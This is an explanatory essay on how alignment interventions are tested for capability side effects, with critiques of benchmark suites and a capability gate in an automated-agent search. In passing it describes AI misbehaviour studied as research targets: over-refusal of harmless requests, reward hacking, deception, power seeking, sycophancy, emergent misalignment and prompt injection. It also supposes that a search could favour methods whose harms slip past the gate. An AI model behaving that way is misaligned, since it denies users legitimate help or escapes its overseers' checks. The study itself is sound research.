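# Model abilities left out when alignment interventions are tested for side effects

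## What a capability check is and what it is supposed to show

Developers first train a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Most developers then deliberately change the model, for instance so that it answers questions politely or declines to help with a poison. Such a change is an intervention, the behaviour it aims at is the target behaviour, and anything else it changes is a side effect. Researchers who publish an intervention usually look for side effects with a capability check, in which they run a handful of standard tests, called benchmarks, on the model before and after the change and compare the scores. The comparison matters because developers have little reason to adopt a safety method that makes their model less capable.

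### How people change a trained model

A pretrained language model is good at continuing text but often bad at doing what a user asks. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Instruction and preference training is meant to close this gap, which *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls an "objective mismatch". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score.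 Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO trained the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained version. Learning from rankings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the ranked pairs directly.

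Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods with different data. The data either pairs harmful requests with refusals or ranks careful answers above others. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe the aim as a model that politely refuses to help build a bomb and ideally also recognises the request when it is disguised. Instruction training alone does not achieve this. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when training InstructGPT, and the model followed most instructions, including harmful ones. They also note that early efforts to make models less toxic had a side effect. Some models became worse at modelling text from under-represented groups because the training data linked those groups with toxicity.

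Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to culture a pathogen. A common approach trains the model on two collections of text at once. Training on the "forget" collection pushes the model away from the correct continuation or scrambles its internal processing, while training on the "retain" collection holds it to its old behaviour. The retain collection has to represent everything else the model knows, so the result depends heavily on what people chose to include.

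Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its trained weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher records a layer's activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's. Adding the resulting vector to the layer's activations while the model runs strengthens the behaviour shown in the first set, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. A multiplier controls the size of the change. In the simplest version, the researcher applies the same vector at every word, even when the topic has nothing to do with honesty.

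### The before-and-after argument

The usual argument starts with the choice of a capability suite, meaning the set of benchmarks that will represent general ability. The researchers score the original model, M₀, on each benchmark, apply the intervention, and score the changed model, M₁, in the same way. For a benchmark b with scoring rule s_b, the result is

Δ_b = s_b(M₁) − s_b(M₀).

If every Δ_b is small, researchers conclude that the intervention has few side effects. On a test that marks each item right or wrong, Δ_b is the number of items the model newly gets right minus the number it newly gets wrong, divided by the total number of items. Gains and losses cancel, so Δ_b can be zero even when a fair number of answers have changed.

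Each Δ_b describes particular answers to particular questions, while the conclusion describes a model. Two inferences have to carry the weight in between.

The items in a capability test are a sample of the questions that somebody could have written for it. On a test of 500 items, a drop of one percentage point is five answers, and luck alone can produce or hide a change of that size. A small difference is therefore good evidence of a small loss only if the test has enough items to reveal a larger one. Formatting can also affect scores. Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, changed scores much more than the intervention they were studying.

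The other inference is from benchmark results to abilities the benchmark does not test. Adding more items of the same kind does not make this inference safer. A million school mathematics problems would measure the effect on school mathematics very precisely but would not show whether the model can read a contract in Portuguese. A decent argument for the inference is that all of a model's abilities depend on the same weights, so an intervention that badly damages those weights will tend to lower every score. How much reassurance this gives depends on what the benchmarks require of the model.

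### Four common benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge. Students collected its questions from practice exams and other free sources in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test portion has 14,079 questions, each with four options. An invented example reads, "A shop lowers the price of its umbrellas, sells more of them and takes in less money. Demand is (A) elastic, (B) inelastic, (C) unit elastic, (D) perfectly elastic." The answer is B. In the original procedure, researchers look at the probability the model gives to each of the four letters as the next word and count the most likely letter as its answer, so the model does not have to write a sentence.

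GSM8K has a test set of about 1,000 school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Here is an invented example: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, burns 9 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 7. How many bags does she fill?" The model writes out its working and arrives at 9. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set and checks only the final number, so faulty reasoning that arrives at 9 still gets full marks.

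IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a short program can verify. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction, such as word limits, forbidden words and required formats. A prompt of this kind, invented here as an example, is "Describe a lighthouse in at least 120 words and do not use any commas." The program counts words and searches for commas but does not check whether the text describes a lighthouse, so 120 comma-free words on any other subject would pass. Zhou and colleagues report a strict score and a loose one, which ignores things like stray bold type or an opening "Sure, here it is".

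MT-Bench comes closest to ordinary conversation. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. For example, a model might have to write a letter inviting the neighbours to a street party, then cut it to three sentences without losing the date. Another language model grades the replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 as a grader agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. On a set of mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

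Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench because people strongly preferred chat-trained models to the pretrained models underneath them, yet MMLU, a knowledge test, could not effectively distinguish the two. An MMLU score can stay flat through a large change in how a model responds to users, which weakens it as evidence that little has changed. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. These methods improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data did better on IFEval. Steady scores on a few benchmarks are therefore fair evidence against general damage, but weak evidence about any particular ability those benchmarks leave out.

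### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of ability that comes with making a model safer or more helpful. Early measurements of it used models far behind current ones, but they show how the argument from before-and-after comparisons works and some of the ways it can go wrong.

Askell and colleagues tested about the mildest intervention available. They gave the model a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, and compared scores with and without it. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, effects they called "taxes/bonuses". On Lambada, scores fell slightly at every model size. They cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce capabilities.

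Ouyang and colleagues then found that GPT-3 did worse on several public benchmarks after RLHF. They tried to reverse the drop by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last training step. These are their scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. "With examples" means that the prompt contained solved examples of the task.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
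|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST), with examples | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| Drawing conclusions (RTE), with examples | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading (SQuADv2), with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and counting (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reading and counting (DROP), no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

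A suite made up of only the top two rows would have shown no loss in performance. Reading and translation scores fell sharply. The repair worked very well on SQuADv2, at least with examples in the prompt, but DROP without examples stayed about twelve points down. That is hard to reconcile with the "minimal performance regressions" in the paper's abstract, although the body of the paper acknowledges that DROP and translation still lag.

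The DROP row without examples also shows how much depends on the choice of "before". The model that had only learned to imitate the contractors was already down to 15.8. Take that model as M₀ and the loss in the final column shrinks from twelve points to about half a point. (The comparison is approximate, because the RLHF runs started from a slightly different imitation-trained model.)

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and used the result as their baseline. Their measurements therefore exclude any loss of ability caused by the conversation training. In repeated rounds of RLHF, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on the chosen answers. Lin and colleagues tracked accuracy on common-sense questions, reading comprehension on SQuAD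 and DROP, and translation from French. As the reward rose, reading and translation kept getting worse. Common sense improved at first and declined only later, so a researcher who tested only common sense and stopped early would have reported an improvement. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF was the best remedy they found, and it reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

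### Abilities a user would miss

Ouyang and colleagues could compare public benchmarks with how customers used their models. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. MT-Bench and IFEval have since narrowed the gap between benchmarks and use, but the usual scores from the four benchmarks give little or no weight to five other abilities.

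Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In Askell and colleagues' example, a calibrated model is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. If a model loses calibration, users can no longer tell from its confidence which answers to rely on and which to look up. MMLU can already be used to check calibration, and Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-3's average confidence on it off by as much as 24 percentage points, but the accuracy score doesn't measure this.

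According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), most benchmarks of program-checkable instructions still centre on English. Someone who writes in Swedish will notice the loss of ability immediately if the reply is in English, as it was in one of the InstructGPT samples that Ouyang and colleagues published.

The ability to handle long inputs matters to anyone who pastes in a whole contract and needs the model to find a clause on page 40 that changes the price.

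A model can refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. A nurse will notice the first problem, called over-refusal, when the model declines a harmless question about overdoses because the question resembles a harmful one. The nurse will trust the model even less if it answers the same question after a rewording.

Tool use means calling outside programs such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. A user notices that a model has lost this ability when it explains the airline's rules correctly but books the flight for the wrong day.

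## Which benchmarks the papers run

The six papers compared here are a small convenience sample from 2025 and 2026. Five present an intervention, and the sixth presents a benchmark for misbehaviour that includes its own capability check. None of them deals with unlearning or activation steering, so the counts below do not describe those methods.

### The six papers

Three of the teams tried to improve a model's behaviour by adding synthetic documents to its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Given questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, a model trained without these documents picked the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained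 with them. After ordinary post-training, the team ran seven benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval, PopQA (factual recall), ARC Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and CUTE (the letters within words).

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special context with a newly invented label. They then trained the model on harmful advice inside that context. Outside it, the model gave misaligned answers less than half as often as one that had seen the label but not the documents. Five of the eight benchmarks in their suite (GSM8K, IFEval, PIQA, PopQA and CUTE) also appear in the suite of Tice and colleagues, probably because the two papers share four authors. The other three are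 MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition).

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,700 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. They ran one capability benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage.

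*Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs MMLU, GPQA Diamond and MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. It also runs XSTest, which checks whether a model declines harmless requests that look harmful. The method it tests, ReasoningGuard, is for models that reason in writing before they answer, and it works without changing the model's weights. It uses the model's internal attention pattern to find the point where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it, and inserts a reminder there that ends, "So, should I even be answering this?" It then samples ten continuations and keeps the one with the most attention on the reminder.

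Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, estimate which weights matter most for safety and retrain only the top 1%. They run MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming), AGNews (sorting news stories into four topics) and MedicalQA (answering health questions).

The sixth paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen such data sets, one at a time, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. They also ran GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, to see whether the models had become less capable.

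| Paper | Knowledge | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Calibration | Other languages | Long inputs | Over-refusal or refusal consistency | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | MMLU, PopQA | GSM8K | – | IFEval | – | – | – | – | – |
| O'Brien and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, PopQA | GSM8K, AIME 2025 | – | IFEval | – | – | – | – | – |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
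| Wang and colleagues | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | – | – | – | – | – | XSTest | – |
| Qi and colleagues | MMLU, MedicalQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Domingues and colleagues | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | – | IFEval | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Papers with a test** | **5** | **5** | **1** | **3** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

The row for Brazilek and Tidmarsh is empty because they run HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and the table has no column for that. Domingues and colleagues track how often models refuse, but on prompts chosen to draw out bad behaviour. A rise in refusals on those prompts need not mean that a model declines harmless requests.

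The columns for calibration, other languages, long inputs and tool use are empty, but the suite for SEDATE, another safety intervention, does include Belebele, a multilingual reading test. For the other three abilities, six papers are too few to show that intervention papers never test them. If a quarter of all intervention papers tested long inputs, a random six would still include none of them about 18% of the time. These six are also not a random sample, and two of them share most of a suite. The counts do support the claim that knowledge and mathematics are tested most often.

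### Gaps that matter more than others

Some dashes in the table mark abilities that an intervention could not have destroyed because the models never had them. Tice and colleagues write that their 6.9-billion-parameter models are not capable of tool use or long-context reasoning, and they trained the models on English text.

Other gaps are harder to justify because the training affected an ability that the suite doesn't test. During midtraining, Tice and colleagues lengthened the input their models could take from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, or word pieces. In two of their three versions, they also added synthetic documents during this stage. The models may have been poor at reasoning over long texts, but they had just learned to read them, and none of the seven benchmarks would show whether the synthetic documents interfered with that learning.

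The eight benchmarks that O'Brien and colleagues run have a similar gap, since none tests whether the model can write or repair a program. Yet their method is meant to let a model keep the useful part of mixed training data while dropping the harmful part, and their first example of a useful part is software engineering. Software tasks also made up a quarter of the 200,000 conversations in their general post-training. The same data included chat in several languages, of which they checked one. They trained on harmful advice in German and ran an automatic language detector on later replies. This shows that the habit of replying in German carried over, but a reply in bad German or with wrong facts would also pass.

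Qi and colleagues' medical questions are closer to ordinary use, but their scoring is coarse. They turn each reply and a reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. A reply that gives the wrong dose in otherwise correct sentences could still score well.

The paper also proposes a second method, for training an already safe model on a new task. It freezes the weights that matter most for safety and trains some of the rest. The "utility" scores for this method come from the task the model was just trained on. Llama 3 8B, for example, rose from 71.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K after training on GSM8K. This shows that the model can still learn the new task, but it doesn't show whether the model's programming ability changed.

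### How large a loss counts as small

Researchers have no common standard for how large a loss is harmless, even for the abilities they do test. Tice and colleagues found an average drop of two to four percentage points, and they describe this result as a "minimal safety tax" and the effects on general capabilities as "minor". The scores below are percentages after post-training. The three right-hand columns differ in when the synthetic documents were added.

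| Benchmark | No added documents | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | Midtraining only | Short final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| PopQA | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| IFEval | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| ARC Easy | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| PIQA | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| CUTE | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The average hides a good deal. In the second column, ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing scores about 50%. The original model was 16 points better than guessing, and the model with documents throughout was only 5 points better. By that measure it lost about two thirds of what it could do on the test. PopQA, meanwhile, started at 11% and had little room to fall, which pulls the average loss down. (Averaging the printed scores also gives a loss nearer 4.6 points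 than 4.)

MMLU scores dropped by six points in two of the three columns. Tice and colleagues write that the scores stayed "largely consistent", which is fair only for the second column. The test has some 14,000 questions, so a six-point drop is far more than luck in the choice of questions would produce.

The researchers had the budget for only one training run per version, so how much identical runs would differ is unknown. They also point out that others had tuned their main source of pretraining text to do well on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, and that adding almost any other text might lower those scores. This is plausible, and a model trained with the same amount of unrelated synthetic text would help test it. Their closest comparison is a model trained with most discussion of AI removed and replaced with more text from the same source. It lost about one point on average, two on ARC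 Easy and one on PIQA. This suggests that changing the training data does not by itself lower scores by 11 points, but it cannot separate the effect of stories about AI from the effect of synthetic text in general.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh make a stronger claim on much less evidence, concluding that their training does not have "harmful side effects on capabilities". On HellaSwag, the original model scored 0.77 and the trained one 0.79, each ± 0.042. If the two scores are independent, the difference is a gain of two points, give or take about six, so the data are also consistent with a loss of four points. The test would probably have missed a loss as large as the one Tice and colleagues report, and it does not measure arithmetic or instruction following.

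Results on their own benchmark of compassion towards animals hint at a side effect. Their model scored higher overall than one they had trained on documents about urban density, a topic with similar politics, but lower on whether it gave realistic, usable recommendations (p = 0.005). They suggest that it may tend not to engage when animals could come to harm. The difference could be chance, because the benchmark has thirteen dimensions and they did not correct for testing so many. If it is real, users would notice the loss, but it would not show up in HellaSwag scores.

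Wang and colleagues report "minimal performance degradation" for ReasoningGuard. On the smallest of their four main models, which has 7 billion parameters, MATH500 fell from 92.9% to 84.5%. MMLU fell by four points on three of the models and rose by one on the fourth. To save computing, they tested on random subsets of the benchmarks, and all their MMLU scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions. A four-point drop would then be about four questions, which could easily be chance on one model but is a little less likely to be chance on three. "Minimal" makes more sense as a comparison with other defences, because ReasoningGuard had the smallest average loss on all four models among the six defences they tested that need no training. With SmoothLLM, another of the six, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on MATH500.

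Domingues and colleagues flag a result as doubtful if the average of their three benchmarks falls by more than five points while misbehaviour rises. Two of their eight models met these criteria, with losses of 6.7 and 5.9 points. One of them, Ministral-3-14B, also had the largest rise in misbehaviour, and they warn that some of that rise may reflect lost ability. A stated threshold is more useful than an adjective because readers can dispute it. But five points on an average is generous, since the model that fell by 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA would have passed.

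### The case for a short suite

Tice and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Domingues and colleagues all ran capability tests to rule out confusion as an explanation for their alignment results. If an intervention makes a model too confused to understand a question, its answers may look more or less aligned for reasons unrelated to its values. A few broad benchmarks are a sensible way to catch this.

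O'Brien and colleagues keep their conclusion within those limits. They write that most scores sit in a narrow band, and that "catastrophic degradations" are not an obvious explanation for their results. Tice and colleagues use the same table for a second purpose, to argue that the loss in capability is no reason to avoid the method. A developer deciding whether to adopt it needs to know about smaller and more specific losses than a check for catastrophic degradations has to detect.

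Computing time is another reason papers leave benchmarks out. Domingues and colleagues had 104 trained models to test. Wang and colleagues compared their method with nine others on graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a single task on one model took between 1 and 20 hours. Each additional benchmark would have to be run for every model or method. This reason applies less to Tice and colleagues, who spent about 20,000 GPU-hours on each pretraining run. A few more tests of a finished 6.9-billion-parameter model would have added very little to that.

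The best defence for leaving benchmarks out is that they may be redundant. TamperBench, a benchmark of how well a model's safeguards survive tampering, found that capability scores tend to move together. Scores on IFEval and MT-Bench, for example, correlate at 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. If that holds in general, a researcher who has run one capability benchmark learns little by running another.

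That figure covers two tests of how a model responds to short requests, mostly in English. Neither test measures calibration, other languages, long inputs, over-refusal or tool use, so the figure can't justify leaving them out. A high correlation can also come from a few badly damaged models that fail at everything, and it is then weak evidence about milder interventions. In the results of Tice and colleagues, IFEval scores never changed by more than a point, while other scores fell by as much as 11 points.

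Wang and colleagues found a more extreme example when they tested Self-Reminder, a rival defence that adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. On their 32-billion-parameter model, it raised MMLU from 87% to 88% and GPQA Diamond from 63.9% to 65%, but lowered MATH500 from 95.5% to 51.8%. Running only the two knowledge tests would have missed the drop in mathematics.

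The model may score lower partly because it reasons for less time. On the 7-billion-parameter model, whose MATH500 score fell from 92.9% to 74.5%, Self-Reminder cut the average written reasoning on those problems from about 3,000 tokens to 1,400. The length barely changed on MMLU. But another defence, ThinkingI, shortened the reasoning on mathematics even more and did less damage, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

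Domingues and colleagues also found that benchmark scores could hold steady while the quality of ordinary replies fell. They had two other language models judge whether each reply made sense and showed an understanding of the prompt. Averaged over the thirteen training sets, Qwen3-8B gained one point on the three capability benchmarks while its share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 points. In three other models, capability scores changed by no more than two points and coherence fell by between 11 and 14. Across all eight models, the changes in capability and coherence correlate at only about 0.36, although eight models is a small sample for such an estimate. The training data was deliberately bad, and the prompts were meant to draw out misbehaviour, so a well-made safety intervention might do far less harm. Still, IFEval was one of the three benchmarks, and one would expect its scores to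 drop when a model stops making sense.

XSTest, the only over-refusal test in the sample, shows how a wider suite can help people design an intervention. Wang and colleagues tested their reminder in three positions on R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. AdvBench and SorryBench are sets of harmful requests, and lower scores on them are better. XSTest scores are higher when a model answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. All the figures are for final answers.

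| Where the reminder goes | AdvBench, harmful answers | SorryBench, requests fulfilled | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very start of the reasoning | 4% | 24% | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 4% | 45% | 0.84 |
| Where the attention pattern changes | 2% | 16% | 0.81 |

On XSTest, the model handles harmless requests much worse when it starts by doubting whether it should answer. On the two harmful sets alone, intervening at the very start looks like a reasonable choice, because it is simpler than reading the model's attention and works better than waiting for the first sentence. MMLU, GPQA Diamond and MATH500 are poorly suited to finding the problem with harmless requests, because an exam question rarely looks like a request for help with a crime.

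## A search gated by three benchmarks

The teams in the previous section ran capability checks to describe finished interventions, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used one to decide which interventions to keep. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten alignment failures, and rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval. A winning method could therefore still cause damage that this check missed.

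### How the search worked

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. An agent read the shared leaderboard, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, it worked out how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

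closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark score does not improve.

The same program ran the capability check, which Chen and colleagues call a gate. It used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, with the same samples for every method and model. The researchers scored MMLU and GSM8K in the usual way, giving the MMLU questions without the chat format. They let the model write out its working on GSM8K because asking for the answer alone made models of this size so inaccurate that the gate could not have detected a real loss. On IFEval, a reply counted only if it followed every instruction in the prompt. The researchers' checker covers 20 of the 25 types of instruction, and the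 five it leaves out include requests for a reply in a particular language.

### How large a loss can pass

The gate rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the benchmarks lies entirely below the untrained model's. With p₀ and p₁ for the accuracies before and after training, n for the number of questions and the standard formula for the intervals, a method fails when

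p₁ + 1.96·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n) < p₀ − 1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Suppose the untrained model gets 60% of the 300 MMLU questions right. The square root is then about 0.028, so the interval extends 5.5 points either way, from 54.5% to 65.5%. If the trained model scores 49%, its interval reaches up to 54.7%. The intervals just overlap, so the method passes even though the model gets 33 fewer questions right. With 200 questions, each interval extends nearly 7 points either way, and a loss of 13 points can pass. Chen and colleagues make a similar estimate of 11 to 13 points, and write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

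This leniency comes partly from the small samples and partly from the rule itself, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is too large to attribute to chance. Chance errors in two separate scores partly cancel, so the margin of error for their difference is about 1.4 times the margin for one score. The gate in effect uses twice the margin for one score. On the same 300 questions, an ordinary comparison of two independent scores would flag a loss of about 8 points.

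### What the ten winning methods cost

Every winning method passed, and every one of them lowered IFEval. The table lists the capability losses that Chen and colleagues describe.

| Failure | Model | Methods tried | Safety gap closed | Capability losses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% | IFEval, 9.5 to 12 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% | IFEval, 9.5 to 12 |
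| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% | IFEval, 9.5 to 12 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% | IFEval, 9.5 to 12 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% | IFEval, 9.5 to 12 |
| Reward hacking (gaming a measure of success) | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% | GSM8K, 10; IFEval, no figure |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% | GSM8K, 5; IFEval, no figure |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% | IFEval, no figure |
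| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% | IFEval, no figure |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% | IFEval, no figure |

The losses of 10 and 5 points are probably on GSM8K, but the wording is ambiguous. According to the appendix, MMLU was flat or higher for eight of the ten winners "and GSM8K on seven, the exceptions being" reward hacking and social bias. Grammatically, the exceptions refer to GSM8K. But seven out of ten leaves three exceptions, and the sentence names only two, which is the right number for MMLU. Either GSM8K also fell in a third case or the count is wrong.

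IFEval scores fell in all ten results, five of them by around 10 points, which is stronger evidence of a loss than any single result. If training had no effect on instruction following, and ties are set aside, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence, because all ten results use the same 200 prompts and several share an untrained model. A real loss is still the most likely explanation. The gate is applied to one method at a time, so it cannot take this pattern into account.

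### Tests that detect smaller losses

Both models answered the same questions, but the gate compares their scores as if they had answered different ones. A paired test takes the overlap into account. McNemar's test, the usual choice for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In a 20-question example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of the other's mistakes and gets 1 question wrong that the other got right, so the test uses only those 9 questions. According to *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paired test detects more than an unpaired one because it controls for how hard each question is.

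*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of the test for checking whether a changed model has lost accuracy. If the change did no harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test calculates the probability of seeing at least as many losses as the model shows under those even odds.

On 200 GSM8K problems, a 10-point drop means that 20 more answers went from right to wrong (losses) than from wrong to right (gains). If 40 answers changed, 30 were losses and 10 were gains. A fair coin tossed 40 times would land heads 30 or more times in only about one of 900 attempts. Even if 100 answers changed, with 60 losses and 40 gains, the probability of at least that many losses by chance would be only about 3%. The five large IFEval drops are similar in size, so this test at the usual 5% level would probably have flagged all of them. It would have needed only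 the record of which answers changed, with no additional questions or computing.

A paired test still passes a method when there is too little evidence of harm, so a test with few enough questions will pass almost any method. In a non-inferiority test, the researcher fixes a margin in advance, say 2 points, and the method passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. With few questions, even a harmless method usually fails this test.

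The number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / m²,

where m is the margin. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives a method with no true effect on accuracy an 80% chance of passing. V measures how much the two sets of answers vary relative to each other. For an unpaired test it is 2p(1 − p), or 0.48 at 60% accuracy, which is also how often two unrelated models of that accuracy would disagree about a question. For a paired test, V is the share of answers that actually flip. A lightly retrained model usually flips far fewer than 48% of its answers, so it needs fewer questions.

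| Test with a 2-point margin | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, 60% accuracy | about 9,400 |
| Paired, 20% of answers flip | about 3,900 |
| Paired, 10% of answers flip | about 2,000 |
| Paired, 5% of answers flip | about 1,000 |

MMLU is large enough for any of these. GSM8K could support a 2-point margin only if few answers flip. IFEval's 541 prompts are too few for that margin even if only 5% of answers flip. If 20% flip, the full benchmark supports a margin of a little over 5 points.

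Chen and colleagues had good reason not to use such a strict test during the search. They had to check every submitted method, and their check takes minutes on one GPU. With 300 questions and unpaired scores, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would reject a harmless method more than nine times out of ten. A search could use the loose gate to discard broken models, then give only the ten winners a strict paired test. The second test should use new questions, because a method selected partly by luck on the first set would still look better than it is if tested on that set again.

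### What a search can learn to get past

Choosing a winner from around 150 candidates per failure can itself make side effects worse. For example, two methods might both make a model ignore instructions hidden in a web page. One also lowers the model's IFEval score by 15 points, so the gate will usually reject it. The other doesn't affect the IFEval score but teaches the model to ignore everything a tool returns, including the flight times the user asked for. None of the three benchmarks involves a tool, so the second method passes and moves up the leaderboard. Over many rounds, a search could come to favour methods whose losses are not measured by the three benchmarks, or are just too small for the gate to reject, even if no agent intends this.

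This is an inference that Chen and colleagues did not test. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the methods that raise the safety score most tend to do more damage somewhere. If damage is unrelated to the safety score, choosing the highest scorer does not select for damage. In the table, the five methods with the largest IFEval losses closed 65% of the safety gap on average, and the other five closed 52%. That fits the assumption, but ten results from different models and benchmarks are very weak evidence. A direct test would compare each winner with randomly chosen methods that also passed, on abilities the gate never measured, such as tool use and long inputs.

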